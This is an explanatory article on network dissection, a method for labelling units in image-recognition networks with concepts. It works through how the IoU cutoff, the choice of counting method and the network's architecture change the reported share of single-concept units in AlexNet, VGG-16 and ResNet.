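# What share of units in vision networks match a single concept? The figures from network dissection and its successors

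## What does network dissection count?

Network dissection is a method for labelling the internal units of an image-recognition network with words. Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017). For each unit, the method finds the regions of many pictures where the unit is most active and compares them with regions that people have outlined and named, such as car, grass or mountain. If the overlap with a named region is large enough, the unit gets that name. Researchers have used the share of labelled units as evidence of how many units in a vision network stand for one recognisable thing and how many respond to a mixture.

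Network dissection counts units in convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition. These networks pass a picture through a stack of layers, and each convolutional layer holds many small filters. A filter is a block of numbers that the network slides across the layer's input, computing one value at every position. The value is high where the input resembles the filter's pattern. The grid of values that one filter produces for one picture is its activation map. Dissection treats each filter, together with its map, as a single detector, called a unit (the literature also uses "neuron", "filter" or "channel"). AlexNet, a 2012 network used for many of the early dissection figures, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, with 256 units in conv5. Each conv5 unit produces a 13 × 13 map for each picture, which is coarse but still shows roughly where the unit is active.

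Training adjusts a network's filters to improve its final answers, and nobody decides beforehand what each unit will respond to. Some units end up responding to a concept that is easy to name. For example, Bau and colleagues show a unit for table lamps in a network that was trained only to tell kinds of places apart. Other units, called polysemantic units, respond to two or more unrelated concepts. They make it harder to interpret a network unit by unit, because you can't tell from a high activation which of the concepts is in the picture.

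The 2017 paper starts from an ideal, the one-hot code, in which each position in a list of numbers belongs to one concept and is non-zero only for that concept. Counting labels seemed a way to measure how close a network comes to this ideal. If a network matched it and the list of concepts were complete, every unit would get a label, and the labelled share would be 100%. If the network instead spread every concept thinly over many units, hardly any single unit would match a concept, and the share would be close to zero. Bau and colleagues expected real networks to lie in between.

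In earlier work from the same group, people looked at the pictures that activated each unit most strongly and wrote down what they saw. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the extended version of the paper, that this does not scale to networks as large as ResNet, a design with more than a hundred layers. A program that applies one rule to every unit does scale, and its results can be compared across networks.

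Still, the share of labelled units may overstate or understate the share that match a single concept. A unit may lack a label because it is polysemantic, or because it responds to something missing from the list. A labelled unit has passed a test for one concept, but it can pass while also responding to others. On the *Network Dissection* website, which accompanies the paper, Bau, Zhou and colleagues called the observations of interpretable units "just a hint". They added that there was not yet a complete understanding of whether such units are evidence of a disentangled representation, in which separate variables represent separate factors of the picture.

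### From activations to a label

The procedure requires a trained network and a collection of pictures with marked regions. Bau and colleagues assembled one such collection, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. It contains 63,305 pictures, according to the slides for Zhou, Bau and colleagues' conference talk, *Network Dissection*.

The program first runs every Broden picture through the network once and stores the activation map of every unit. It does not train the network further.

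The program then sets a threshold for each unit. It pools the unit's activations over every position of every map and finds the level that only 0.5% of them exceed. If $a_k$ denotes the activations of unit $k$, the threshold $T_k$ satisfies $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. A conv5 unit of AlexNet has 169 × 63,305 activations, or about 10.7 million, and some 53,500 of them exceed the threshold. That is less than one position per picture on average, so in many pictures the unit has no active region.

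Giving each unit its own threshold removes differences in scale between units. It also removes differences in how often they respond, because every unit is counted as active at the same number of positions, whether it responds rarely or is moderately active on half the collection. Activations below a unit's top 0.5% have no influence on its label.

The map is much smaller than the picture, so the program enlarges it to the size of the human annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages. It anchors each value at the centre of its receptive field, the patch of the picture that can influence that value. All pixels of the enlarged map at or above $T_k$ form the unit's region $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ for picture $\mathbf{x}$. Every pixel in the region counts equally, however far its activation exceeds the threshold.

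What remains is a comparison of outlines. Bau and colleagues treat the unit as if it were a program for marking out cars, then as a program for marking out grass, and so on through the whole list. For a layer of 256 units and 1,197 concepts that makes 306,432 comparisons. The score in each of them is the intersection over union (IoU). With $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ for the region that carries the label of concept $c$, the formula is

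$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

The bars stand for the number of pixels. The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them. The score is 1 when the two sets of regions are identical and 0 when they never overlap.

Suppose a unit is active on 5,000 pixels in the whole collection, the concept "car" covers 10,000, and 1,500 pixels belong to both. The union is 5,000 + 10,000 − 1,500 = 13,500 pixels, and the IoU is 1,500 / 13,500, or 0.11. The sums run over pictures before the division takes place, which makes a difference. Here is one way in which the same totals could arise from three pictures:

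| | Unit's region | Car | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 0.75 |
| Picture B | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Picture C | 3,500 | 0 | 0 | 3,500 | 0 |
| All three | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 13,500 | 0.11 |

Someone who saw only pictures like A would call the unit a very good car detector. The score for the whole collection is far lower because it also includes the large car the unit missed in B and the area without cars where it was active in C. The average of the three separate scores would have been 0.25.

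The program keeps the highest-scoring concept for each unit. If that score exceeds 0.04, a threshold chosen by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), the unit counts as a detector of the concept. The unit in the example has an overlap of 1,500 pixels and would have passed with 577. Their released code has 0.005 and 0.04 as default settings, so anyone who runs it unchanged uses both values.

Bau and colleagues state that one unit might detect several concepts, but they keep only the top-ranked one for their analysis. A unit that clears the cutoff for both cars and waterfalls would add one to the count, just like a unit that clears it for cars alone. This matters if the count is meant to measure how many units stand for one thing, because the procedure sets aside the lower-ranked matches, which are its most direct evidence of polysemantic units.

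### Why the sums leave some pictures out

For a given concept, the formula sums only over pictures that have at least one label from the same category as the concept. The categories are scene, object, part, material, texture and colour.

The reason is that Broden merges several older collections whose annotators did not all label the same kinds of things. Suppose that picture C in the table comes from a collection of textures, where an annotator labelled the whole picture "striped" and nobody marked any objects. We can't tell from the annotation whether the 3,500 active pixels show a car, so counting them as errors would lower the unit's score because of a gap in the labelling. The program therefore drops picture C when it scores "car", which shrinks the union to 10,000 pixels and raises the IoU from 0.11 to 0.15.

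If C were instead a street scene with a marked tree and bench, it would be kept. The missing "car" label would then suggest that there is no car, if the annotator was thorough. But the restriction applies to whole pictures, so it does not correct for an unmarked car behind the marked bench. According to a comment in Bau and colleagues' code, ignoring pixels that have no label in the category "does not work that well", so the program does not use that option.

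As a result, when the program picks a unit's highest score, it compares scores calculated from different sets of pictures. Every pixel in Broden has a colour name, so the score for "green" covers the whole collection, while the score for "striped" covers only the pictures with texture labels. The 0.5% allowance applies to the collection as a whole, so a unit that is mostly active on close-ups of fabric may be active on far more than 0.5% of the area in the texture pictures and on far less elsewhere. This does not make the top label wrong, but the comparison between a texture and an object is less direct than it appears in a single ranking.

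### Counting units or counting concepts

Once every unit has a best label and a score, at least five numbers can describe the layer:

- Detectors are the units whose best concept exceeds the cutoff.
- The labelled share is the number of detectors divided by the number of units in the layer.
- Unique detectors are the different concepts that at least one unit matches. Despite the name, this is a number of concepts. Ten units for grass make ten detectors and one unique detector.
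- The ratio of unique detectors, as Zhou and colleagues define it, is the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units.
- The matched vocabulary is the number of unique detectors divided by the number of concepts on the list.

The labelled share is the relevant figure for how many units stand for one concept, because it alone gives the fraction of units that passed the test. When Bau and colleagues compare the "interpretability" of layers, however, they generally mean the number of unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues defend this choice on the ground that it better measures the diversity and coverage of the concepts in a network. But the number of unique detectors can rise while the labelled share stays the same, if units that used to share a label come to have different ones.

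The ratio of unique detectors is the number of different concepts detected divided by the number of units. It is easy to mistake for the share of units that match a concept, but units that share a label lower it, even if each is a flawless detector. The ratio also has a ceiling in wide layers. ResNet-152 ends in a layer of 2,048 units, so if each unit has one label from a list of 1,197, the ratio cannot exceed about 58%, however well the units match their concepts.

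The percentage depends on whether one counts all detectors or only unique ones. In the conference slides, under the heading "Histogram of object detectors", Zhou and colleagues give 81 detectors among 256 units (32%) and 40 unique detectors (16%), for the same layer and at the same cutoff, an IoU above 0.04. A reader who sees only one of these percentages can't tell which count it uses unless the definition is given.

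These figures are for the conv5 layer of AlexNet. The slide also lists 365 categories, beginning with living room, kitchen and coast, which identifies the training data as Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 classes of scene. The 2017 paper also makes heavy use of an AlexNet trained on Places205, an older collection with 205 classes. The slides show unit 79 for car and unit 107 for road, but in MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page for the Places205 network late in its training, the best car unit is number 74 and the best road unit is number 91. Since unit numbering is arbitrary and varies between training runs, the slides evidently show a different network.

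Given the slide's heading, the figures 81 and 40 cover objects only. The 81 excludes units that match a texture, scene, part, material or colour but no object. The labelled share of this layer across all six categories is therefore at least 32% and probably higher.

It is also unclear which units the 81 includes. The released program lists the best concept in every category for each unit, so a unit can have up to six candidate labels. The script that draws histograms with this same heading counts every unit whose best object scores above 0.04, even if a texture fits that unit better. Another script in the release, which plots results by layer, counts each unit once, under its top label, as the paper describes. It seems likely that the 81 came from the histogram script, though the slides do not confirm this. If it did, some of those units may have a top label that is not an object. The lower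 bound of 32% holds either way, because each of the 81 units has at least one concept above the cutoff.

In the sample code's summary script, the entry for unique detectors over all categories is the sum of the detectors in each category, duplicates included, so the total in the saved table is too high. The accompanying plotting script skips that entry and draws the categories separately, so its charts are unaffected.

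Results pages covering all categories at two points in the training of the Places205 network show the number of detectors diverging from the number of unique detectors. Early in training, according to MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, ten units are labeled "grass" and nine "sky". Late in training, the most common label is "tree", with six units.

| | AlexNet, Places365 (objects only) | AlexNet, Places205, early in training | AlexNet, Places205, late in training |
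|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 81 | 88 | 99 |
| Unique detectors | 40 | 29 | 61 |
| Labelled share | 32% | 34% | 39% |
| Ratio of unique detectors | 16% | 11% | 24% |
| Matched vocabulary | 7% of 584 objects | 2% of 1,197 concepts | 5% of 1,197 concepts |

Between the two moments, the number of different concepts more than doubled, while the share of labelled units rose by about four percentage points. The network therefore became far more interpretable by the paper's preferred measure, but the number of units matching anything on the list changed rather little. Most of the change was in which concepts the labelled units matched.

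The percentages in the bottom row are small mainly because the number of units limits how many concepts a layer can match. A layer of 256 units with one label each could match at most 256 of the 1,197 concepts, or 21%, even if every unit were a perfect detector of a different concept.

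## How many units were labelled, and how did architecture change the number?

About 38% of the units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 match an object in Broden, compared with 32% in AlexNet. Both networks were trained on photographs of places. These shares are calculated from counts in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, the slides for a workshop talk by Zhou, Bau and colleagues. The slides also cover training on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes.

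| Objects only, IoU above 0.04 | AlexNet, Places | ResNet, Places | AlexNet, ImageNet | ResNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 256 | 2,048 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Detectors | 81 | 774 | 49 | 858 |
| Unique detectors | 40 | 84 | 21 | 75 |
| Labelled share | 32% | 38% | 19% | 42% |
| Ratio of unique detectors | 16% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Detectors per matched object | 2.0 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 11.4 |

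The slide does not show which training set each pair of counts belongs to, but the assignment in the table is fairly safe. The pair 81 and 40 matches the known figures for AlexNet trained on Places365. Bau and colleagues report that ResNet-152 has fewer unique object detectors when trained on ImageNet than when trained on Places365, which fits 75 against 84. The slide says only "ResNet", but ResNet-152 is the version that the group trained on both datasets.

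These shares are again lower bounds because the counts cover only objects. ResNet has the larger share with either training set, six percentage points higher on Places and more than twice as high on ImageNet.

### The ranking depends on the count

In 2017, Bau and colleagues ranked networks by the number of unique detectors over all categories. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG-16 is a plain stack of 16 layers, and GoogLeNet has 22 layers that combine filters of several sizes. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues add DenseNet-161, which ranks second. Each of its layers receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the same block.

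Zhou and colleagues conclude that deeper architectures seem to be more interpretable, though they note that the structure of individual layers also differs. The ranking only roughly supports this. VGG-16 ranks above GoogLeNet, and ResNet-152 above DenseNet-161, although the lower-ranked network in each pair has more layers. Width doesn't explain the order either, because the last convolutional layer has 512 units in VGG-16 and 1,024 in GoogLeNet. The networks also differ in the resolution of their final maps, which for a standard input is 14 × 14 in VGG-16 and 7 × 7 in ResNet-152. Five networks are too few to isolate the effect of each difference.

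By the ratio of unique detectors, Zhou and colleagues find that VGG comes first. (For VGG, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, both papers present the counts as bars in a chart and give no values in the text.) The reason a wide layer does badly on this measure is easiest to see by splitting the ratio into two factors. With $U$ for unique detectors, $D$ for detectors and $N$ for units,

$$\frac{U}{N} = \frac{D}{N} \cdot \frac{U}{D}$$

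The first factor is the labelled share. The second is the number of different concepts per detector, which falls when several units have the same label. On Places, ResNet has a slightly larger first factor than AlexNet, but it has 9.2 detectors for each matched object, compared with AlexNet's 2.0, so its ratio is about a quarter of AlexNet's. To equal AlexNet's 16%, ResNet would need detectors for 320 different objects. Broden has only 584 objects, and many of them are rare.

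The ratio is therefore biased against wide layers. The number of unique detectors has the opposite bias, since a wide layer has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues warn that this number might favour large networks. The labelled share has neither bias, because it would stay the same if a layer doubled in width and the new units matched concepts as often as the old ones.

A network can also match more concepts without matching them better. On the project website, Bau and colleagues show the two best units for five objects in three networks trained on Places365:

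| IoU of the best unit | House | Dog | Train | Plant | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0.142 | 0.216 | 0.293 | 0.126 | 0.172 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.137 | 0.203 | 0.145 | 0.139 | 0.164 |
| VGG-16 | 0.070 | 0.205 | 0.126 | 0.086 | 0.150 |

VGG-16 has more unique detectors than GoogLeNet, but GoogLeNet scores higher for every object here except dog, where the two are nearly equal. Five objects are a small sample, and Bau and colleagues selected them for display. Still, the table is a reason not to assume that units in a higher-ranked network match their concepts more cleanly.

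All five designs are convolutional and date from 2012 to 2017. The counts may not carry over to vision transformers, a later design that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

### A second group counts VGG-16

Researchers outside MIT have repeated the count for VGG-16. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, were developing a way to split the explanation of a network's answer into separate parts, and they needed network dissection as a method to compare against. They dissected two VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet. One comes from TorchVision, a widely used software library, and the other is the network that Bau's group had released. Conv4_3 and conv5_3 are the last layers of the network's fourth and fifth blocks, and each has 512 units. The entries are unique detectors at the 0.04 cutoff:

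| | TorchVision, conv4_3 | TorchVision, conv5_3 | Bau's group, conv4_3 | Bau's group, conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10 | 31 | 10 | 38 |
| Parts | 15 | 24 | 14 | 20 |
| Scenes | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Materials | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Textures | 22 | 24 | 20 | 28 |
| Colours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 51 | 96 | 47 | 102 |

Chormai and colleagues chart the percentage of units behind each category, but we can calculate a minimum for the labelled share from the table. Each unique detector requires at least one unit, so at least 96 of the 512 units in conv5_3 (19%) have a label in the TorchVision network and at least 102 (20%) in the other. For conv4_3, the minimums are 10% and 9%. The actual shares are probably well above these values, because repeated labels are common. If every unit in conv5_3 keeps its best label however low the score, the 512 units share only 144 concepts in either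 network.

The two networks were trained separately, and their totals differ by less than a tenth. Chormai and colleagues also found that their result for the released network resembles the one on Bau's website, even though they had converted the network to different software. Their written formula sums over only the pictures that contain the concept being scored, while the 2017 formula sums over all pictures with any label from the concept's category. Taken literally, the narrower sum would ignore a car unit's responses in street scenes without cars, which would raise scores. But they worked from the MIT group's code and got similar results, so this is more likely a loose description than a different calculation.

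These counts fit the ranking by unique detectors. Among networks trained on ImageNet, AlexNet has detectors for 21 different objects, the two VGG-16 networks for 31 and 38, and ResNet for 75. The counts fit VGG's lead in the ratio less well, since the ratio for objects alone is 6% and 7% in the VGG-16 networks and 8% in AlexNet. VGG's lead may come from the other five categories, which Zhou and colleagues include in their ranking. The two groups may also have counted objects differently. Chormai and colleagues count an object only if it is a unit's top label, while the figures in the MIT slides may include units that match a texture or a part better than they match the object.

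Over all categories, the VGG-16 ratio of 19% or 20% is lower than the 24% for the AlexNet trained on Places205. This does not contradict the ranking, because the networks were trained on different data, and the training set also affects the ratio.

### From early to late layers

In most of these comparisons, Zhou and colleagues use only the last convolutional layer of each network, where they found the most detectors for high-level concepts. A figure such as 38% for ResNet is therefore the share for a favourable layer, not for the whole network.

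In AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, the later layers have more detectors for objects and scenes. In the VGG-16 table, the number of different concepts roughly doubles between conv4_3 and conv5_3. The number of textures rises only a little, while the number of objects triples or nearly quadruples and the number of scenes goes from 1 to 10 or 11. Both layers have the same number of units, so width doesn't explain the increase.

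For AlexNet, the extended paper gives exact numbers for every layer, but they come from human judgement. Three raters looked at the picture patches that activated a unit most strongly, and each wrote a short phrase for it. Zhou and colleagues took the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the raters disagreed, and asked raters whether it was valid. They call a unit interpretable if its phrase passed. The network had learned from Places205:

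| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable units | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Share of the layer | 59% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 76% |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
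| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colour and texture units make up nearly all the interpretable units in conv1 and less than a fifth of them in conv5, while the share of object units rises with depth. Conv4 has more object units than conv5 only because it is wider; they make up 33% of its units, compared with 45% in conv5. Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the way layers build on each other. A conv5 unit can combine the results of four earlier layers, over a much larger part of the picture than the small patch of pixels a conv1 unit works on directly.

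The share of interpretable units changes less across layers than the kind of concept does. The share dips at conv2 and then climbs to 76%. A dissection count may exaggerate the difference between early and late layers, because the Broden list of concepts suits late layers better. Bau and colleagues found that Broden's colours and textures described only a minority of the interpretable units in conv1 well.

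The human raters' figure of 76% for conv5 is almost twice the 39% that dissection gave for a Places205 AlexNet late in its training. Raters could use any phrase, and no minimum overlap applied. They also saw only the strongest responses, so a unit that responds most strongly to lamps but more weakly to several other things could still pass as a lamp unit. The human count therefore probably overestimates the share of single-concept units. The dissection count can be too low because it misses every unit whose concept is not on the list.

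### Widening one layer

AlexNet and ResNet differ in depth, width and much else. Bau and colleagues also tried to vary the width within one design. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers (the final layers, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer) and widened conv5 from 256 to 768 units. They averaged each conv5 unit's activation map into a single number and connected the 768 averages directly to the scores for the 365 classes of place.

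After training on Places365, the wide network classified places with accuracy only 0.5% lower than the standard AlexNet's. It had many more detectors in conv5 and many more unique detectors. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues also tripled conv2, conv3 and conv4. This version gained unique detectors in those layers as well, and its accuracy was about 0.5% higher than the standard network's.

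When the group widened conv5 further, to 1,024 and then to 2,048 units, the number of unique detectors did not rise significantly. If that number stays constant while the layer grows from 768 to 2,048 units, the ratio of unique detectors to units falls by more than 60%.

Bau and colleagues offer two explanations for the levelling off, but their experiment does not decide between them. AlexNet may have a limited capacity to separate the factors that make up a picture. Or there may be a limit to how many separate concepts help with recognising places, leaving additional units nothing new to detect. ResNet-152 provides a partial test, because in this comparison it was built for the same 365 classes and detects 84 different objects. If the wide AlexNets level off well below 84, the task can't be what limits them, and limited capacity becomes the better explanation.

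In the first step of the experiment, Bau and colleagues compared the 768-unit network with the standard AlexNet, which still had its fully connected layers. This changed both the width and the way conv5 feeds into the output, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of width. In the new design, each unit's average contributes directly to the class scores, which might by itself favour units that respond to recognisable objects. A 256-unit network with the same averaging step would have separated the two effects. The later steps, from 768 units upwards, do not use the standard AlexNet as a baseline, so the levelling off is the more secure result.

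### Is the share in ResNet small?

Freiesleben (2023), a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, considers these results much weaker than their reputation. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, he argues that networks probably do not represent human concepts in single units. As part of his case, he writes that even in ResNet "only a small fraction of units" has an IoU above 4% with some concept, and that only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden match any unit. He adds that most concepts match many units, up to 37 for airplanes.

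The claim about units conflicts with the MIT group's own numbers. In ResNet, 774 or 858 of 2,048 units pass the cutoff for an object, depending on the training set. That is 38% or 42%, before counting textures, parts or scenes. The weaker claim that most units lack any label could still be true, depending on how many of the units without an object label match something in the other categories. Freiesleben does not explain how he arrived at "a small fraction". He may have used the ratio of unique detectors, which is only 4% for objects in ResNet, mainly because many units share a label.

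His figure for the concepts is harder to check because the slides count only objects. A quarter of Broden's 1,197 concepts is about 300. The slides give 84 of 584 objects (14%) for the Places network and 75 (13%) for the ImageNet network, so a quarter overstates ResNet's coverage of objects. The objection is also stronger for ResNet than for AlexNet, whose conv5 has too few units to match more than 21% of the concepts. ResNet has more units than Broden has concepts, yet most object concepts still go unmatched.

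But the fraction of Broden's concepts that were matched doesn't tell us how many units match a single concept. Many of the objects in Broden are of little use for sorting photographs into kinds of places, so every unit in a network trained for that task could perfectly detect some concept while most of the list remained unmatched. The fraction of matched concepts is relevant to the claim that networks learn the same set of concepts as people do. Freiesleben also doubts that claim, and the low fraction supports his doubt.

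ResNet has on average 9 to 11 detectors for each object it detects, whereas a one-hot code has a single position per concept. In ResNet-152, objects with many detectors do not have noticeably worse ones. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the number of units that detect an object and the average IoU of those units. They also observe that detectors for the same object differ in the appearance they respond to, even within one network. Some of the 37 airplane units may respond to different kinds or views of airplanes, which Broden can't distinguish because it has only one label for airplanes.

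## How does the overlap cutoff change the share?

The share of units that match a concept depends heavily on the IoU cutoff. In the conv5 layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, 39% of the units pass at a cutoff of 0.04. At least 67% would pass at 0.02, and no more than 11% at 0.08.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a different cutoff gives a different number of detectors, but claim that their qualitative results are insensitive to the choice because the "relative orderings remain stable". That is, a network that ranks above another at one cutoff should also rank above it at others. Zhou and colleagues repeat the claim in the extended paper. The 2017 paper shows no counts at any other cutoff and gives no reason for choosing 0.04 over 0.03 or 0.05. Even if the claim is right, it supports only the rankings, because the order could be the same whether the labelled share was 10% or 70%.

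### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

Some algebra shows how much overlap a unit needs. Let $q$ be the fraction of all pixels where the unit is active, $p$ the fraction that the concept covers, and $i$ the fraction that belongs to both. With $t$ for the IoU,

$$t = \frac{i}{p + q - i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad i = \frac{t}{1+t}\,(p+q)$$

Dividing $i$ by $q$ gives the part of the unit's region that lies on the concept (its precision). Dividing $i$ by $p$ gives the part of the concept that the unit's region covers (its coverage):

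$$\text{precision} = \frac{t}{1+t}\left(1 + \frac{p}{q}\right), \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{t}{1+t}\left(1 + \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

At the cutoff, $t/(1+t)$ is 0.04/1.04, or 0.0385. The activation quantile sets $q$ to 0.005, though only approximately, because enlarging the map changes the active area a little. What the cutoff demands then depends only on the size of the concept:

| Pixels that the concept covers | Precision needed | Coverage needed | Highest possible IoU |
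|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4.0% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 23% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 19% | 4.8% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 42% | 4.2% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 81% | 4.0% | 0.05 |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4.0% | 0.04 |

A unit passes the cutoff if at least 7.7% of its region falls on a concept the same size as that region. It needs 19% for a concept that covers 2% of the pixels, which is still far more than the 2% expected from a randomly placed region, and 81% for a concept that covers 10%. The same cutoff is therefore lenient for small concepts and severe for large ones, and the labelled share combines the results for both.

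An IoU cutoff of 0.04 can be lenient. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) reports that dissection labels one ResNet-18 unit "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, enough to pass, although the unit responds to sports fields in general. The average scene category in Broden covers well under 0.5% of the dataset's pixels. If bullrings do too, less than a tenth of the unit's region lies in pictures of bullrings.

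Low precision doesn't by itself show that a unit responds to several things. A conv5 map in AlexNet has 169 positions, each covering about 0.6% of the picture, so the active region around a small object will include some of its surroundings. Annotators may also have missed some of the objects. But coarse maps and blurred outlines can't explain failures that appear when one scores a unit only on whether the whole picture contains the object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) did this for units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that network dissection had labelled as object detectors. The units had poor hit rates, missing many pictures of the object, and high false-alarm rates, often responding to pictures of something else.

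The precision formula also limits how many concepts one unit can match. If the concepts never share a pixel, their precisions can't add up to more than 100%. At the 0.04 cutoff, a unit could therefore match up to 13 concepts that each cover 0.5% of the pixels, or up to 5 that each cover 2%, but it would still add only one to the count.

A pass rules out a second, equally large concept only if the precision exceeds 50%. This requires an IoU above 1/3 for concepts that cover 0.5% of the pixels, and above 0.11 for concepts that cover 2%. The highest IoU among the units that Bau and colleagues display on their website is 0.293, for a train unit in ResNet-152. A cutoff of 1/3 would reject even that unit, so raising the cutoff alone can't establish that a unit has only one concept.

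### Concepts that cannot pass

The last column of the table is a ceiling. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(p, q)}{\max(p, q)}$$

With $q$ at 0.005, the ceiling is below 0.04 for any concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels. A unit could be active only on a large concept and still get no label, because its top 0.5% of activations can fill only a small part of the concept's area.

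Both limits assume that the sums run over the whole collection, but the program scores each concept only on pictures with some label from the same category, so $p$ and $q$ are fractions of the pixels in those pictures. For colours this makes no difference, because every pixel in Broden has a colour name. Eleven colours share all the pixels, so the average colour covers 9.1% of them and has a ceiling of 0.055. Common colours have lower ceilings. If black covers a fifth of the pixels, for example, a perfect detector of black would score 0.025 and count as unlabelled.

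Scores from a self-supervised AlexNet, which learned without human labels, fit this. MIT CSAIL's results page for the network's conv5 layer, *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, lists ten units with "black" as their best label, and none scores above 0.02. All eleven colour units that pass the 0.04 cutoff are labelled red, yellow or purple. The black units may be poor detectors, but at this quantile we can't distinguish a poor detector of a very common colour from a perfect one.

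Scenes have the opposite problem. Broden has 468 of them with 38 pictures each on average, and annotators gave the scene label to the whole picture. The rarest scenes have ten pictures, which is 0.016% of the 63,305 pictures in Broden and would put them below the 0.02% limit. But if each picture has only one scene label, the scene subset contains about 17,800 pictures, and ten pictures make up 0.056% of it. This raises the maximum possible overlap to 0.11, so a unit can qualify as a detector for even the rarest scenes.

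Matching a ten-picture scene is still difficult. To reach an overlap of 0.04, a unit that is active on 0.5% of the subset must cover 38% of the total area of those ten pictures. A unit that responds to one characteristic object in each picture, such as the altar in a church, is unlikely to cover that much. The value of $q$ can also differ from 0.5% within a subset. A unit that is active almost only in scene-labelled pictures could be active on as much as 1.8% of their area, which would lower the ceiling for a ten-picture scene to about 0.03.

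Some units may lack a label because their concept is too common or too rare for the test. The labelled share then underestimates the share of units that match one concept, while the lenient treatment of small concepts makes it an overestimate. The two errors may not cancel, because they affect different units.

### Recounting one layer

For the late stage of the Places205 AlexNet, MIT CSAIL lists the best concept and IoU of all 256 units in conv5, including those that fail the cutoff. This makes it possible to recount the layer. The page rounds the scores to two decimals, so a unit shown at 0.08 may lie just above or just below that value, and most of the recounts are ranges:

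| IoU cutoff | Detectors | Labelled share | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 171–236 | 67–92% | 96–116 |
| 0.03 | 109–171 | 43–67% | 67–96 |
| 0.04 | 99 | 39% | 61 |
| 0.05 | 60–85 | 23–33% | not recounted |
| 0.08 | 21–27 | 8–11% | 19–25 |
| 0.10 | 12–17 | 5–7% | 11–15 |

Halving the cutoff roughly doubles the number of detectors, and doubling it leaves about a quarter of them. No gap in the layer's scores separates good matches from bad ones. Almost a tenth of the layer, 24 units, scores between about 0.035 and 0.045. Lowering the cutoff to about 0.035 would raise the share to 43%, and raising it to about 0.045 would reduce the share to 33%.

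The average score in this layer is 0.041, almost exactly the cutoff, but a few high scores pull it up. Most units fail, and the median unit scores only about 0.03. Mu and Andreas dissected the last 512-unit layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and found a higher average best score for a single concept, 0.059. We can't work out from that average how many units pass at 0.04, but because scores can't be negative, at most 74% of them can reach 0.08 and at most 59% can reach 0.10.

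The cutoff also changes which kinds of concepts appear among the labels. At 0.04, the AlexNet layer has 51 detectors for objects, 36 for textures, 5 for scenes, 4 for parts, 2 for materials and 1 for a colour. Raising the cutoff to about 0.08 leaves 14 of the object detectors, 8 of the texture detectors and none of the scene detectors. The best scene detector, for cockpits, scores only 0.06. This may be partly because scene labels cover the whole picture, which makes a high overlap hard to reach for a unit that is active in only one part of each picture.

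Repeated labels also nearly disappear at a stricter cutoff. The 99 detectors at 0.04 match 61 different concepts, while the 27 units with scores of about 0.08 or more match 25. The labelled share and the ratio of unique detectors are therefore almost equal for this layer at the stricter cutoff, so much of the difference between them at 0.04 comes from weaker matches.

Human ratings give a rough check on where the cutoff should be. For an AlexNet trained on Places205, human raters considered 194 conv5 units interpretable, and Bau and colleagues report that raters found the dissection label descriptive for 71% of them. If that percentage applies to all 194 units, about 138 labels were apt, 39 more than the number of units that pass at 0.04 in the recounted layer. A cutoff of about 0.03 would bring the count closest to 138. This doesn't show that 0.03 is the correct value, because a phrase only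 had to fit most of a unit's strongest responses, which is a weaker condition than matching a concept across the whole collection.

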